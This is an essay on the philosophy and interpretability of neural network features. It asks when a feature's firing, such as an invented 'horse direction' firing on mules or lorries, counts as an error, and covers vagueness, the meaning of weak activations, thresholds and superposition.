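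But a vague word normally has borderline cases between its clear cases and its clear non-cases, and rival contents needn't follow this pattern. "Horse" applies to the sleeping horse but not to the dusk cow, while the reverse is true of "horse-like outline", and neither animal lies between the clear cases and the clear non-cases.

Martínez separates vague content from content with no single answer by asking what remains unclear once every vague term has a precise replacement. In his example, a creature has a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near, and most such things are peaches. Even if "peach" were defined by DNA and "orange" by wavelength, it would still be unclear which of the two the mechanism represents. The same test works on the horse direction. Suppose "horse" means membership of one species, and "horse-like outline" means a match of at least 80% to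 a template. Each content then clearly includes or excludes every mule, but the cow at dusk is still included by one and excluded by the other.

By 2024 Bergman had concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon from the indeterminacy in teleosemantics, and that realists about indeterminacy have to defend their view without appealing to vagueness.

### Three theories of vagueness applied to the mules

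Suppose the direction represents horses, in an everyday sense of "horse" that has no sharp boundary. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all 50 near-horses in the test set as mules that are equally horse-like, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction fired on 40 of them. We count its not firing on the other 10 as representing that there is no horse.

On a theory of degrees of truth, "this is a horse" can be partly true. If it is true of a mule to degree 0.5, a feature with that content is half correct and half wrong whether it fires on the mule or stays silent.

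Supervaluationists count a claim as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable lines run from 0.4 to 0.8, some include mules and others exclude them, so a firing on a mule is neither correct nor an error.

Epistemicists hold that a sharp line already exists but that nobody can know where it is. On their view, each firing on a mule is either correct or an error, but we cannot find out which.

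| Theory | One firing on a mule | Mistakes across all 50 mules |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of truth | half correct, half wrong | 25, adding up the degrees |
| Supervaluation | neither correct nor an error | 10 on some acceptable lines, 40 on others |
| Epistemicism | correct or an error, unknowably | exactly 10 or exactly 40, unknowably |

On the supervaluationist account, no single response to a mule is definitely a mistake, yet the direction definitely makes at least 10 mistakes. If the line includes mules, the 10 silences are misses, and if it excludes them, the 40 firings are false alarms. Vagueness can justify treating mules as horses or not doing so, but it can't justify treating identical mules differently.

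Each theory has a well-known problem. If truth comes in degrees, it is hard to say what makes a mule a horse to degree 0.5 and not 0.51. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, raises a related puzzle about features by asking what it would mean to halve the strength of "royal" if it is part of the meaning of "king". A mule activates the horse direction at about half strength, but whether that activation represents a degree of truth depends on what weak activation means.

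Supervaluation removes one sharp line but seems to add two others, at 0.4 and 0.8. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness, and it is Bergman's main reason for changing his mind about the analogy. An indeterminacy profile also has a sharp boundary, since a content is either in the set or not. Giving a state two profiles, {P, Q} and {Q, R}, would not blur that boundary, because a state that meets the conditions for both profiles meets the conditions for P, Q and R, and so has the single profile {P, Q, R}.

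Bergman prefers an explanation he finds in Millikan's work. People keep using a word like "tall" because it is useful when the thing described is close enough to a clear case. How close is close enough varies with the situation, and the history of successful uses contains no cutoff. In a network, a feature's firing on a mule might have lowered the loss on some training pictures and raised it on others, depending on the label and the rest of the scene, in which case the training history would contain a tendency but no cutoff.

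Epistemicism, the view that vague terms have sharp boundaries we can't know, has been defended by Timothy Williamson but isn't widely accepted. It looks particularly odd for a network whose weights and training data are fully recorded. An epistemicist could reply that nobody could find the boundary even with a complete record, if tiny differences in training or use would move it in ways nobody could work out. The boundary can't be the threshold a researcher sets for counting a feature as firing, because then no firing could ever be an error.

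If the content is "horse", firing on the 30 dusk cows and 20 lorries is an error under all three theories, because these are clearly not horses.

### Content that depends on the explainer

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that the person doing the explaining chooses among rival contents. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she is a realist about vehicles, the internal states that carry content, but gives a pragmatic account of content itself. A theory can describe an internal state, the mathematical function it helps to compute, and what it regularly varies with. She calls the claim that the state represents a face or a horse a gloss, which researchers add because it suits their purposes. In her *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that mental and neural states have accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss. In *Content is pragmatic*,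 she argues that even Shea's naturalistic account secures determinate content only by appeal to pragmatic considerations.

On this view, someone searching a photograph archive for horses can correctly report that the direction made 90 errors in its 280 firings. A researcher who studies how networks process shape might describe the same direction as a detector of horse-like outlines and report only 20 errors, if the horses, dusk cows and near-horses all have that outline. Both counts depend on the description chosen, so this view gives up on finding a state that is wrong by its own standard. It still doesn't make every label acceptable, because the firing rates, and so the fit of each label, are the same whoever describes them.

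Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies with a defense of realism. He accepts Egan's two conditions, that content explains something only if scientists use it to tell internal states apart, and only if a natural relation determines it, rather than what is convenient to communicate. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques meets both conditions. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. They found that a cell's response depended on a dot product, the sum of the 50 numbers after each is multiplied by the cell's sensitivity to it. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds perform the same calculation. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao told the two kinds apart by content.

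Egan could answer that the explanation needs only the fact that one cell varies with shape and another with appearance, since her account of the theory already includes reliable correlations between internal states and the world. Heemskerk's decoding requirement goes further. Like the use-based view, it limits a state's content to what the rest of the system can extract, regardless of what an experimenter's probe can read. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode, and that Chang and Tsao's hypothesis about the brain needs further tests. Interventions make such tests easier in an artificial network.

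The decoding requirement would rule out some contents, but it probably wouldn't separate "horse" from "horse-like outline" if later layers process both the same way. Heemskerk thinks content needs to be only as determinate as other things that scientists test, so he doesn't demand that separation. His view leaves room for some of the indeterminacy that Bergman accepts.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan's position is stable, calling its two halves "uneasy bedfellows". The tension is easy to see in artificial networks, where researchers often find a direction by searching for one that matches a concept they have chosen. If the concept reflects their purposes, the decision to treat that direction as a vehicle may reflect them too.

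### Content that depends on the rest of the network

Some work on sparse autoencoders assumes a strong feature hypothesis, often without saying so. According to this hypothesis, everything a network computes can be described in terms of features, each stored as a direction and each with one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Researchers have found many directions with recognisable contents, but this supports only the weaker claim that networks store some things this way.

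There are several reasons to doubt the strong version. A direction might count the steps of an internal procedure, so that no picture or sentence would correspond to it. Another might mark a noun as plural when the network is choosing a verb, even though the passages that activate it most strongly suggest a narrower topic. A network's behavior might also reflect information that no feature stores. For example, a chess program can find a better move by searching thousands of positions without representing why the move is better. If it chooses badly, the mistake may belong to the whole system, and no single feature need have misrepresented anything.

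Sara Pernille Jensen, a philosopher at Oslo, described a more formal difficulty at TU Dortmund's 2025 workshop *Machine Learning meets Scientific Understanding*. She assumes Harding's three criteria and argues that they often fail to determine the content of representations spread over many units. In one of her examples, total energy is the sum of kinetic and potential energy, so any two of these quantities determine the third. A layer that represents two of them will therefore function the same way whichever two they are, so we can't tell which two it represents.

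The number of errors a layer makes can depend on which quantities it represents. Suppose a system's kinetic energy is 3, its potential energy is 4 and its total energy is 7, but the layer's activations correspond to 3, 5 and 8. The layer has made one error if it represents kinetic and potential energy, but two if it represents potential and total energy. It has made at least one error on every reading, so its state is incorrect even if nothing determines which reading is right.

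Jensen's argument concerns what we can detect. On a purely use-based view, only function could settle which two quantities the layer represents, so it follows that there is no fact about this. A teleosemanticist could still look for such a fact in the training history. Jensen also notes that the problem doesn't arise when each unit depends on a single variable.

Grindrod defends holism, the view that expressions mean what they do partly because of their relations to other expressions. On this view, a word's meaning in a language model lies in which words are close to it and how close they are. Sparse autoencoders seem to suggest instead that "king" is built from features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod replies that a set of parts can rebuild an activation without being parts of its meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten vertical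 strips, some strips could help rebuild many words, but none would carry a piece of their meaning.

The latents that researchers find also seem unsuited to be basic units of meaning. When a small language model processes "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, its most active latent responds to forms of the verb "grow", so the other latents can add little to the word's meaning. Grindrod's random sample of 25 latents from a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, includes ones for salt, roofing and air conditioning. Grindrod therefore treats features as items on the same level as words, within the same web of similarities.

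If a feature's content depends on its similarity to other features, as holists hold, then whether a firing on a mule is unusual may depend on what other features the network has. Suppose the nearest neighbours of "horse" are "pony", "donkey" and "cow" in one network, and "pony", "mule" and "donkey" in another. The two "horse" features share two neighbours out of three, so they have the same content only to a degree. The first might cover mules, while the second network has a separate feature for them. But similarity alone doesn't settle which animals a "horse" feature covers, so a holist needs something more before any firing counts as an error.

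Grindrod also requires features to be countable, because a web needs separate items to connect. Directions, however, are continuous, so there is always a third between any two. Grindrod doubts that anything meaningful lies halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning, and concludes that the space of meanings is at least partly discrete, with possible exceptions for words like "tall". "Horse" and "donkey" might be another exception, since a direction halfway between them could well fit mules.

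### Whether vagueness can excuse any error

If a horse feature's firing on a mule can be neither right nor wrong, a defender of the feature might say the same about every awkward case, calling a cow a borderline horse and a lorry a more distant one. No firing would then count as an error, and the disjunction problem would return in another form.

Vagueness doesn't excuse the error in the cow example, where the problem is poor visibility. Dusk makes the animal harder to identify, but it doesn't make a cow any more like a horse, and in good light the animal would clearly be a cow. Someone defending the feature would have to claim instead that its content is, or includes, "horse-like outline". That claim is about which of several rival contents the feature has, and it needs evidence from training or use.

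The claim also implies that the 20 dusk cows on which the direction did not fire are misses, if they have the same outline. A defender who applies "horse-like outline" to the 30 firings and "horse" to these 20 cows is choosing whichever content makes the feature look more accurate each time. Neither content covers the lorries, so those 20 firings remain errors.

The defender could then add "horse or lorry front" to the list of candidates. Like Artiga, Bergman treats ruling out such contrived contents as a general problem for philosophy, which teleosemanticists needn't solve. A philosopher can reasonably take that position, but a researcher trying to classify a disputed firing needs a more definite rule.

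A boundary fixed before anyone has seen the disputed case would supply one. For the horse direction, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the candidate contents.
2. Show raters well-lit photographs of many animals, without telling them how the network responded.
3. Count an animal as a borderline horse if between 20% and 80% of the raters call it a horse.
4. Run the network on new pictures and apply the same boundary to every firing and every silence.

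If 45% of the raters call a mule a horse and 1% call a cow a horse, the 40 firings on near-horses are borderline and the other 50 unexpected firings are errors. If 5% call a zebra a horse, even a weak firing on a zebra later is also an error. The researcher may decide afterwards that the boundary was in the wrong place, but the revised boundary is a new hypothesis, and she has to test it on pictures she didn't use to revise it.

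The raters' answers show where it becomes unclear whether the English word "horse" applies, but the feature's own content may be unclear in different cases. To find those cases, the researcher could use the training labels or measure how later layers treat a separate set of near-horses. She would still have to set the boundary of the unclear cases before looking at the disputed firings.

The boundary she sets in advance could also be far too generous, so she should report the range of accuracy it allows. With 40 borderline firings, between 68% and 82% of the 280 firings are correct, depending on how many of the borderline ones count as correct. If all 90 unexpected firings are treated as borderline, the range runs from 68% to 100%, and someone searching for horses learns only that about two-thirds of the detections are clear cases.

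## What weak activation means

The horse direction responds to a mule at about half its usual strength. If activation measures how good an example of a horse the animal is, half strength is about right for a mule and there is no error. If it measures how likely it is that the picture contains a horse, half strength indicates uncertainty, and a clear photograph of a mule gives little reason for that. Activation could also measure how much of the picture the animal fills, or it might not measure anything.

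### Four readings of half strength

Suppose we scale the direction so that a typical clear horse gives an activation of 1, and some other picture gives 0.5.

On the degree-of-membership reading, the thing in the picture is halfway to being a horse. The activation depends on the animal, not the viewing conditions, so a horse in fog should still give 1.

On the probability reading, an activation of 0.5 means that the evidence in the picture makes a horse about as likely as not. A single activation of 0.5 is not an error if the picture has no horse, just as a forecast of a 50% chance of rain is not an error if the day stays dry. Errors show up over many cases. If 200 pictures give 0.5 and only 40 contain horses, the direction is badly calibrated.

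The activation might instead measure amount or salience. A horse in the foreground would activate the feature more strongly than one on the horizon, and a passage about horses would activate it more strongly than a brief mention of one. An activation of 0.5 for a small, distant horse would then be correct.

If the 0.5 activation is noise, it has no content of its own. It might be interference from other features in superposition, or something that training never removed. If later layers ignore it, the activation is hard to call a mistake about horses.

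Each reading predicts something different when the picture changes.

| Change to the picture | Degree | Probability | Amount | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the blur from a horse | no change | rises towards 1 | no change | no regular pattern |
| Swap a clear horse for a clear mule of the same size | falls to about half | falls to 0 or stays near 1 | falls to 0 or stays the same | no regular pattern |
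| Double the size of a clear horse | no change | no change | rises | no regular pattern |
| Shift the whole picture by a few pixels | no change | no change | no change | may change a lot |

The entries for probability and amount in the mule row assume that "horse" has a sharp boundary, which either includes mules or excludes them.

### Sharpening the pictures

A blurred picture of a horse and a clear picture of a mule both produce an activation of 0.5. When a researcher replaces each picture with a sharper photograph of the same scene, the activation for the horse rises to 0.95, while the activation for the mule stays at 0.5.

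The result for the horse fits the probability reading, since the blur hid evidence that the sharper picture supplies. It counts against a pure degree-of-membership reading, because the animal was fully a horse even when blurred. The result for the mule fits the degree-of-membership reading and counts against the probability reading, on which a clear view should have moved its activation towards 0 or 1.

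So neither reading explains both results alone, but a combination does. Let P(k) be the probability, given the picture, that the animal is of kind k, and let m(k) be the degree to which that kind counts as a horse. The activation could be the expected degree of membership,

a = Σ P(k) · m(k).

If the blurred picture is equally likely to show a horse (m = 1) or a cow (m = 0), a is 0.5. A clear picture of a mule also gives 0.5, because P = 1 and m = 0.5. The formula makes the new prediction that a blurred picture equally likely to show a mule or a cow should give 0.25. When the researcher sharpens that picture, the activation should rise to 0.5 if the animal is a mule and fall to 0 if it is a cow.

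Edge strength could confound the test, because sharper pictures have stronger edges, which may raise the activation whatever the picture shows. The mule is a poor control for this because its picture was already clear, so the researcher should also sharpen a blurred mule and a blurred cow. If the cow's activation rises as well, the edges are probably responsible.

The direction might also be measuring how well a shape matches a horse-like outline. Blur weakens the outline, so sharpening would raise the activation even if probability had nothing to do with it. To separate the two, the researcher could leave the animal's pixels alone and put a stable behind it. The stable makes a horse more likely but doesn't improve the outline. (The direction may respond to stables directly, so she would also need a picture of an empty one.)

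The training labels are the most awkward confound. If half the annotators called mules horses, the best estimate of the probability that a clear mule has the label "horse" is 0.5, and sharpening will not change it. The researcher could retrain the network with every mule labelled "not a horse". An activation that tracks the probability of the label should then fall towards 0 on clear mules, whereas one that tracks resemblance to a horse might stay where it was. However, retraining could also change what the direction responds to.

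Confidence and category boundaries are hard to separate in people too. Koriat and Sorka (2017) had people repeatedly judge whether items belonged to a category. People were more confident in the answer they gave more often, and the results suggested that confidence reflects how likely a person is to reach the same decision next time. Someone who is 50% confident that a mule is a horse may have seen the mule clearly but be unsure whether mules count as horses.

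Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, compares accounts on which a statement can be partly true with accounts on which it is true or false but we are uncertain which. He finds little reason to prefer either for a single concept, since both assign numbers from 0 to 1, but they differ when concepts are combined. For example, suppose "this is a horse" has the value 0.5 for a mule. A common rule for partial truth gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' two values, so "this is a horse and not a horse" also gets 0.5, while its probability is 0.

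This suggests a test with two features. A clear mule could be a horse to degree 0.6 and a donkey to degree 0.7. But if nothing can be both, the probability that it is a horse and the probability that it is a donkey can't add up to more than 1. So if clear mules give 0.6 on the horse direction and 0.7 on a donkey direction, at least one of those numbers isn't a calibrated probability.

### A curve detector's weak activations

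The most detailed study of one neuron's weak activations is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which examined neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron responds to curves at one orientation and fires in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and "opposing" curves, without seeing the activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so that the rare strong activations were well represented.

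The strongest activations came from clean curves at the right orientation. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or defective in some other way. Values near zero, measured before the network sets negatives to zero, came mostly from images with straight lines or no arc, though some showed curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves turned further than that.

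This ordering fits the degree reading, and a test with artificial images also supports it. Cammarata and colleagues drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves, and the activation rose as the shapes became rounder. The drawings were clear and complete, so poor visibility can't explain the intermediate values. But "degree" here means closeness to the neuron's preferred shape in its preferred orientation. An arc rotated by 30° is still a perfect arc, and it activates this neuron less only because the neuron is tuned to another orientation.

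The activations also showed signs of noise, as tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved them by several standard deviations. A researcher who wants to interpret an activation of 0.5 should therefore average over many slightly different versions of the picture.

Weak activations far outnumber strong ones, so a count of firings mostly reflects the weak ones. Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each activation by its size, as a rough measure of its influence on later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

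They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to misfires on noisy images. Cammarata had started seeing afterimages of curves, which made faint ones hard to judge. For each image, the team also visualised which signals from the previous layer had driven the neuron, and many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain subtle curves. This is good evidence that the neuron was responding to curve signals, but weaker evidence that the pictures contained curves, because the previous layer could have produced those signals in error.

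### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Few characters are borderline cases of Arabic script, so degree of membership can't explain much of the weak activation in a latent for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) followed up an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, in which a sparse autoencoder had found such a latent. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. Arabic's share was 98% among tokens with activations above 5, but only 25% among tokens that barely activated the latent.

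Even 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, so the weakest activations still carried information. The probability reading predicts the rise from 25% to 98%, but noise would also produce it, since small disturbances can cause weak activations more easily than strong ones. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a very similar latent that was more specific at the weakest activations. Some of the first latent's weak activations were therefore probably due to chance in that model's training run.

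Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text even where the latent was only about half as active, though the effect was smaller. In a one-layer model, an activation changes the scores of possible next tokens roughly in proportion to its strength. These scores are on a log-odds scale, so halving the activation can cut the probability by much more than half. If Arabic has a 1% chance of coming next and a full activation adds 6 to its log-odds, the chance rises to 80%, while half the activation adds 3 and raises it to only 17%. Tests of the probability reading have to allow for this nonlinear relation.

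In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained much larger autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose four latents because these were easy to interpret, and had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text). They checked some of the ratings by hand. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. A latent for transport infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

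*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible reasons why weak activations match the label less well. The strength might represent confidence, or the latent might respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The autoencoder might have separated the features badly, other features might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because any of them would produce this result.

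Thinking about the cases can narrow down what some weak activations mean. A different bridge isn't partly the Golden Gate Bridge, and when a text names another bridge, it is clear which bridge is meant. If such a text reliably gives a weak activation, the latent's content is probably wider than the label, something like "famous landmarks of this sort", with the Golden Gate Bridge at the centre. But the latent could also be raising the probability that the text will mention the Golden Gate Bridge next, which is a reasonable prediction in a passage about San Francisco.

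The sharpening test can also be applied to text. "We drove over the bridge from San Francisco" doesn't specify which bridge. Adding "to Marin" points to the Golden Gate Bridge, and adding "to Oakland" points to the Bay Bridge. If the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature rises after "to Marin" and falls to zero after "to Oakland", the original activation was tracking probability. If the activation stays at half strength after "to Oakland", relatedness is the better explanation.

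An apostrophe latent in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) showed the same pattern. Most of its activations, particularly the strong ones, were on apostrophes, and the weaker ones included other punctuation marks. A comma is clearly not an apostrophe, so weak activation here seems to reflect how much a mark resembles an apostrophe more than how likely it is to be one.

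More recent work has begun to compare whole distributions of activation instead of only the strongest cases. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how far apart two concepts' activations are using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. This kind of measure could help with the horse direction, which fires on 95% of clear horses and 80% of near-horses. Those rates are similar, but if activations cluster near 1 for horses and near 0.5 for near-horses, the two distributions barely overlap. The distance would then show that the network responds to the two groups differently, but not which of the four readings explains the difference.

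### Comparisons with human judgement

If activation strength measures degree of membership in a human concept, it should fall where people begin to hesitate to apply the concept. Emerson describes a 1973 experiment in which the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. They named typical shapes consistently and intermediate ones inconsistently. Later work found that the same person may also judge a borderline case differently on different occasions. A researcher could test whether activation follows this pattern by plotting the share of people who call the animal in each photograph a horse against the direction's activation on that photograph.

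Misra and Rayz (2021) looked for gradedness in a model's output in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*. They tested RoBERTa, an early language model, after it had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it 13,410 pairs such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and "It is warm in the living room". For "warm" and "hot", the model's score for "follows" tended to rise gradually with the temperature.

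They compared these scores with a proposal by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy-set theory, that "very" squares a degree of membership. If a room is warm to degree 0.7, it is very warm to degree 0.49. The scores for "hot" roughly matched the square of the scores for "warm", as if "hot" meant "very warm". At 70 degrees in the living room, for example, "warm" scored 0.902, whose square is 0.81, while "hot" scored 0.713. The model also handled Celsius badly, and at 50°C its scores leaned more towards "cold" than "hot".

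Misra and Rayz warn that these scores are probabilities, not degrees of membership. Their test also compares the model with a formula, so a good fit wouldn't show that the model gives intermediate scores in the cases where people hesitate. A graded output doesn't imply a graded feature inside the network, since a network can combine many sharp features into a smooth score.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined the activations of a whole layer. They gave two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, 100 sentences from each of six categories, and divided the distance between two categories by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

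| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation broadly follows how distinct people find the concepts. The two academic pairs support this only weakly, because BERT separated the supposedly closer pair slightly more. The fall to 1.012 for hate speech is much larger, and asking the models to classify the tweets didn't restore the separation.

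Vagueness may not have caused the fall. The academic pairs differ in subject and vocabulary, while all the tweets come from one platform and concern one election. Comparing sentences that have an odd number of words with sentences that have an even number would probably also give a ratio near 1, although that distinction isn't vague. Ponde and colleagues also found that sleeping and standing cats produced nearly identical patterns of activation in two image classifiers, though people can easily tell them apart. They relied on earlier research for evidence that people disagree about hate speech, and didn't measure disagreement on these tweets. A closer test would use tweets on one subject that differ in how much people agree about them, and check whether a particular feature has middling activations where agreement is low.

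### How a threshold creates and removes errors

Whatever activation strength measures, a researcher who counts firings has to choose a threshold, and her choice affects how many errors she finds. Suppose the invented example used a fairly low threshold of 0.2, and she now raises it to 0.6. This excludes all 40 near-horses, on which the feature's activation was about 0.5. Suppose the feature still fires on 170 of the 190 clear horses, 12 of the 30 dusk cows and 2 of the 20 lorry fronts.

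| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firings | 280 | 184 |
| Precision for "horse" | 68% | 92% |
| "Horse": false alarms + misses | 90 + 10 = 100 | 14 + 30 = 44 |
| "Horse, dusk cow or near-horse": false alarms + misses | 20 + 40 = 60 | 2 + 118 = 120 |

The broad label gives fewer errors with the low threshold, and "horse" gives fewer with the high one. The network and its activations are the same in both columns, so a researcher could make the direction look like a broad detector or a narrow one by changing the threshold, which exists only in her analysis. Raising the threshold removes 76 false alarms for "horse" but adds 20 misses, all of them clear horses that had activated the direction.

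The same issue came up with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the latent is active, so naming it after its strongest activations gives false reassurance. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations affect behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. They had also observed that rounding small activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the autoencoder much less accurate.

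Weighting activations by strength avoids a sharp cutoff. If the firings average 0.9 for clear horses, 0.5 for dusk cows and near-horses, and 0.3 for lorries, clear horses account for 81% of the total activation, compared with 68% of the firings. But a small activation can matter more than its size suggests. A reply in the post's comments describes a later feature that adds the Golden Gate Bridge latent to one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge latent's strong activations can't explain what the later feature does when both inputs are weak.

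A researcher can set a less arbitrary threshold by checking how later neurons use the direction. Suppose the only later neuron that takes input from the horse direction computes max(0, a − 0.55), where a is the activation. Activations of 0.5 on mules then have no effect, and the 40 firings counted at the lower threshold aren't claims that the rest of the network uses. If the later neuron instead multiplies the activation by a weight, there is no cutoff, and a mule has half the effect of a horse. The researcher should then ask whether half the effect was appropriate for a mule, rather than whether the feature fired.

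## Several concepts in one neuron or direction

The horse direction may have fired on 20 of the 100 lorry fronts because the network stores several concepts in the same neurons. Vagueness can't explain those firings.

### Reading one concept out of a mixture

Suppose a layer stores the strengths of several concepts at once. Write x_i for the strength of concept i in the current picture, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and give each concept its own direction w_i. The state of the layer, h, is the sum

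h = Σ x_i w_i.

A later neuron reads concept j by taking the dot product of h with w_j, which measures how far the state extends in that direction. If every direction has length 1, the result is

w_j · h = x_j + Σ x_i (w_i · w_j),

where the sum runs over all concepts except j. The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. For directions of length 1, w_i · w_j is the cosine of the angle between them, so perpendicular directions don't interfere. But a layer has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when concepts are in superposition, some of their directions have to overlap.

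The formula assumes that the state for a picture of two things is roughly the sum of the states for each. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) by giving an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. Adding the first two states gave a good approximation of the third. The same was true of photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. Over ten further examples, the sums matched the combined states significantly better than a baseline did. Adding the pictures' raw pixels gave no such advantage.

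### Five directions in a plane

A layer with two dimensions might represent five concepts as directions spaced evenly around a circle, in the order horse, lorry, guitar, teapot, ladder. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so lorry and ladder, the neighbours of horse, each add 0.31 to the horse reading. Guitar and teapot are 144° away from horse and each subtract 0.81.

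The later neuron can remove small amounts of interference by adding a fixed number, called a bias, to every reading and then setting negative results to zero. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour.

| In the picture | Horse reading | After the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Lorry | 0.31 | 0 |
| Lorry and ladder | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Horse and lorry | 1.31 | 1.00 |
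| Horse and guitar | 0.19 | 0 |

The horse neuron fires at 0.31 for a lorry with a ladder on its roof, although there is no horse. It does not fire for a horse beside a guitar, which is a miss.

A bias of −0.62 would stop the false firing, but it would also cut the reading for a horse alone to 0.38. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that learned this pentagon, and found that the networks made the directions slightly longer to compensate for the bias. The longer directions bring the reading for a horse alone back to 1.00, but they also raise the reading for a lorry with a ladder to 0.45.

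A more sophisticated way of reading the layer might not help either. The lorry and ladder directions add up to exactly 0.62 times the horse direction, so a picture with a lorry and a ladder produces the same state as a picture with only a horse, present at strength 0.62. If strengths can vary, no method that reads only this layer can tell the two pictures apart.

Such a picture may be rare. Suppose each concept appears at full strength in 5% of pictures, independently of the others. In 100,000 pictures, the neuron fires on about 4,560 of the 5,000 that contain a horse. It also fires on about 214 without a horse, all of which contain a lorry and a ladder but no guitar or teapot.

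### Whether the false firing is an error

With these numbers, the label "horse" has an intersection over union of 87%. Adding "or a lorry and a ladder with neither guitar nor teapot" raises it to 92%, because the neuron fires on every picture in that group. Fit measures therefore count the neuron's firing on these pictures as correct, even though the group is an accident of where the five directions lie.

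On a theory based on training, the neuron's firing for a lorry with a ladder is an error, provided that training included such pictures. Elhage and colleagues trained their networks to minimise the squared difference between each reading and the true strength. For a picture of a horse alone, a reading of 0.69 adds about 0.10 to the loss, while a reading of 0 would add 1. About 4,070 of the 100,000 pictures show a horse alone, and the neuron's response to these lowers the total loss by roughly 3,700. The 214 false firings raise it by only about 20, so training kept the neuron for its response to horses despite them. If no training picture showed a lorry with a ladder, the training history doesn't settle whether the firing is an error, just as it didn't for cows at dusk in the daylight set.

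On the use-based view, whether the firing misrepresents the scene depends on what later layers do with a reading of 0.31. If concepts vary in strength, later layers that receive only this state have to treat a lorry with a ladder the same way as a faint horse. They might add a faint mane, for example, and the firing would then misrepresent the scene. If every concept is either absent or fully present, a later neuron could ignore readings up to 0.31 with little loss of accuracy. The firing would then have no effect, so there would be no claim that could be wrong.

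On Bergman's view, the firing is still an error under both candidate contents, "horse" and "horse-like outline". A third candidate could be "anything that pushes the state towards the horse direction", but no firing could violate that standard. For Egan, the firing is an error relative to the label, which is unusually easy to defend here because whoever builds the example decides which concepts are present.

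"Error" seems the best verdict. The disjunctive label fits better, but reordering the directions around the circle would change it, even if the network's task and its use of the horse reading stayed the same.

### What the toy models found

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with known concepts, weighting some more heavily in the loss. When five concepts were often present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

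Storing another concept helps the network but also causes interference, which does less harm when concepts are rare because two of them seldom appear together. To measure how much room a concept gets, Elhage and colleagues divided the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared overlaps of all directions, including its own, with it. In the pentagon, this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or two-fifths of a dimension for each concept.

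These results depend on setting negative readings to zero. In the simplest case, two concepts share a single dimension, with horse as +1 and lorry as −1. A neuron that keeps only positive values detects horses, and one that reverses the sign before doing this detects lorries. Both fail when a horse and a lorry appear together, because their values cancel to 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that readings of this kind account for nearly all the variation in both concepts as they become rarer. A purely linear reading leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

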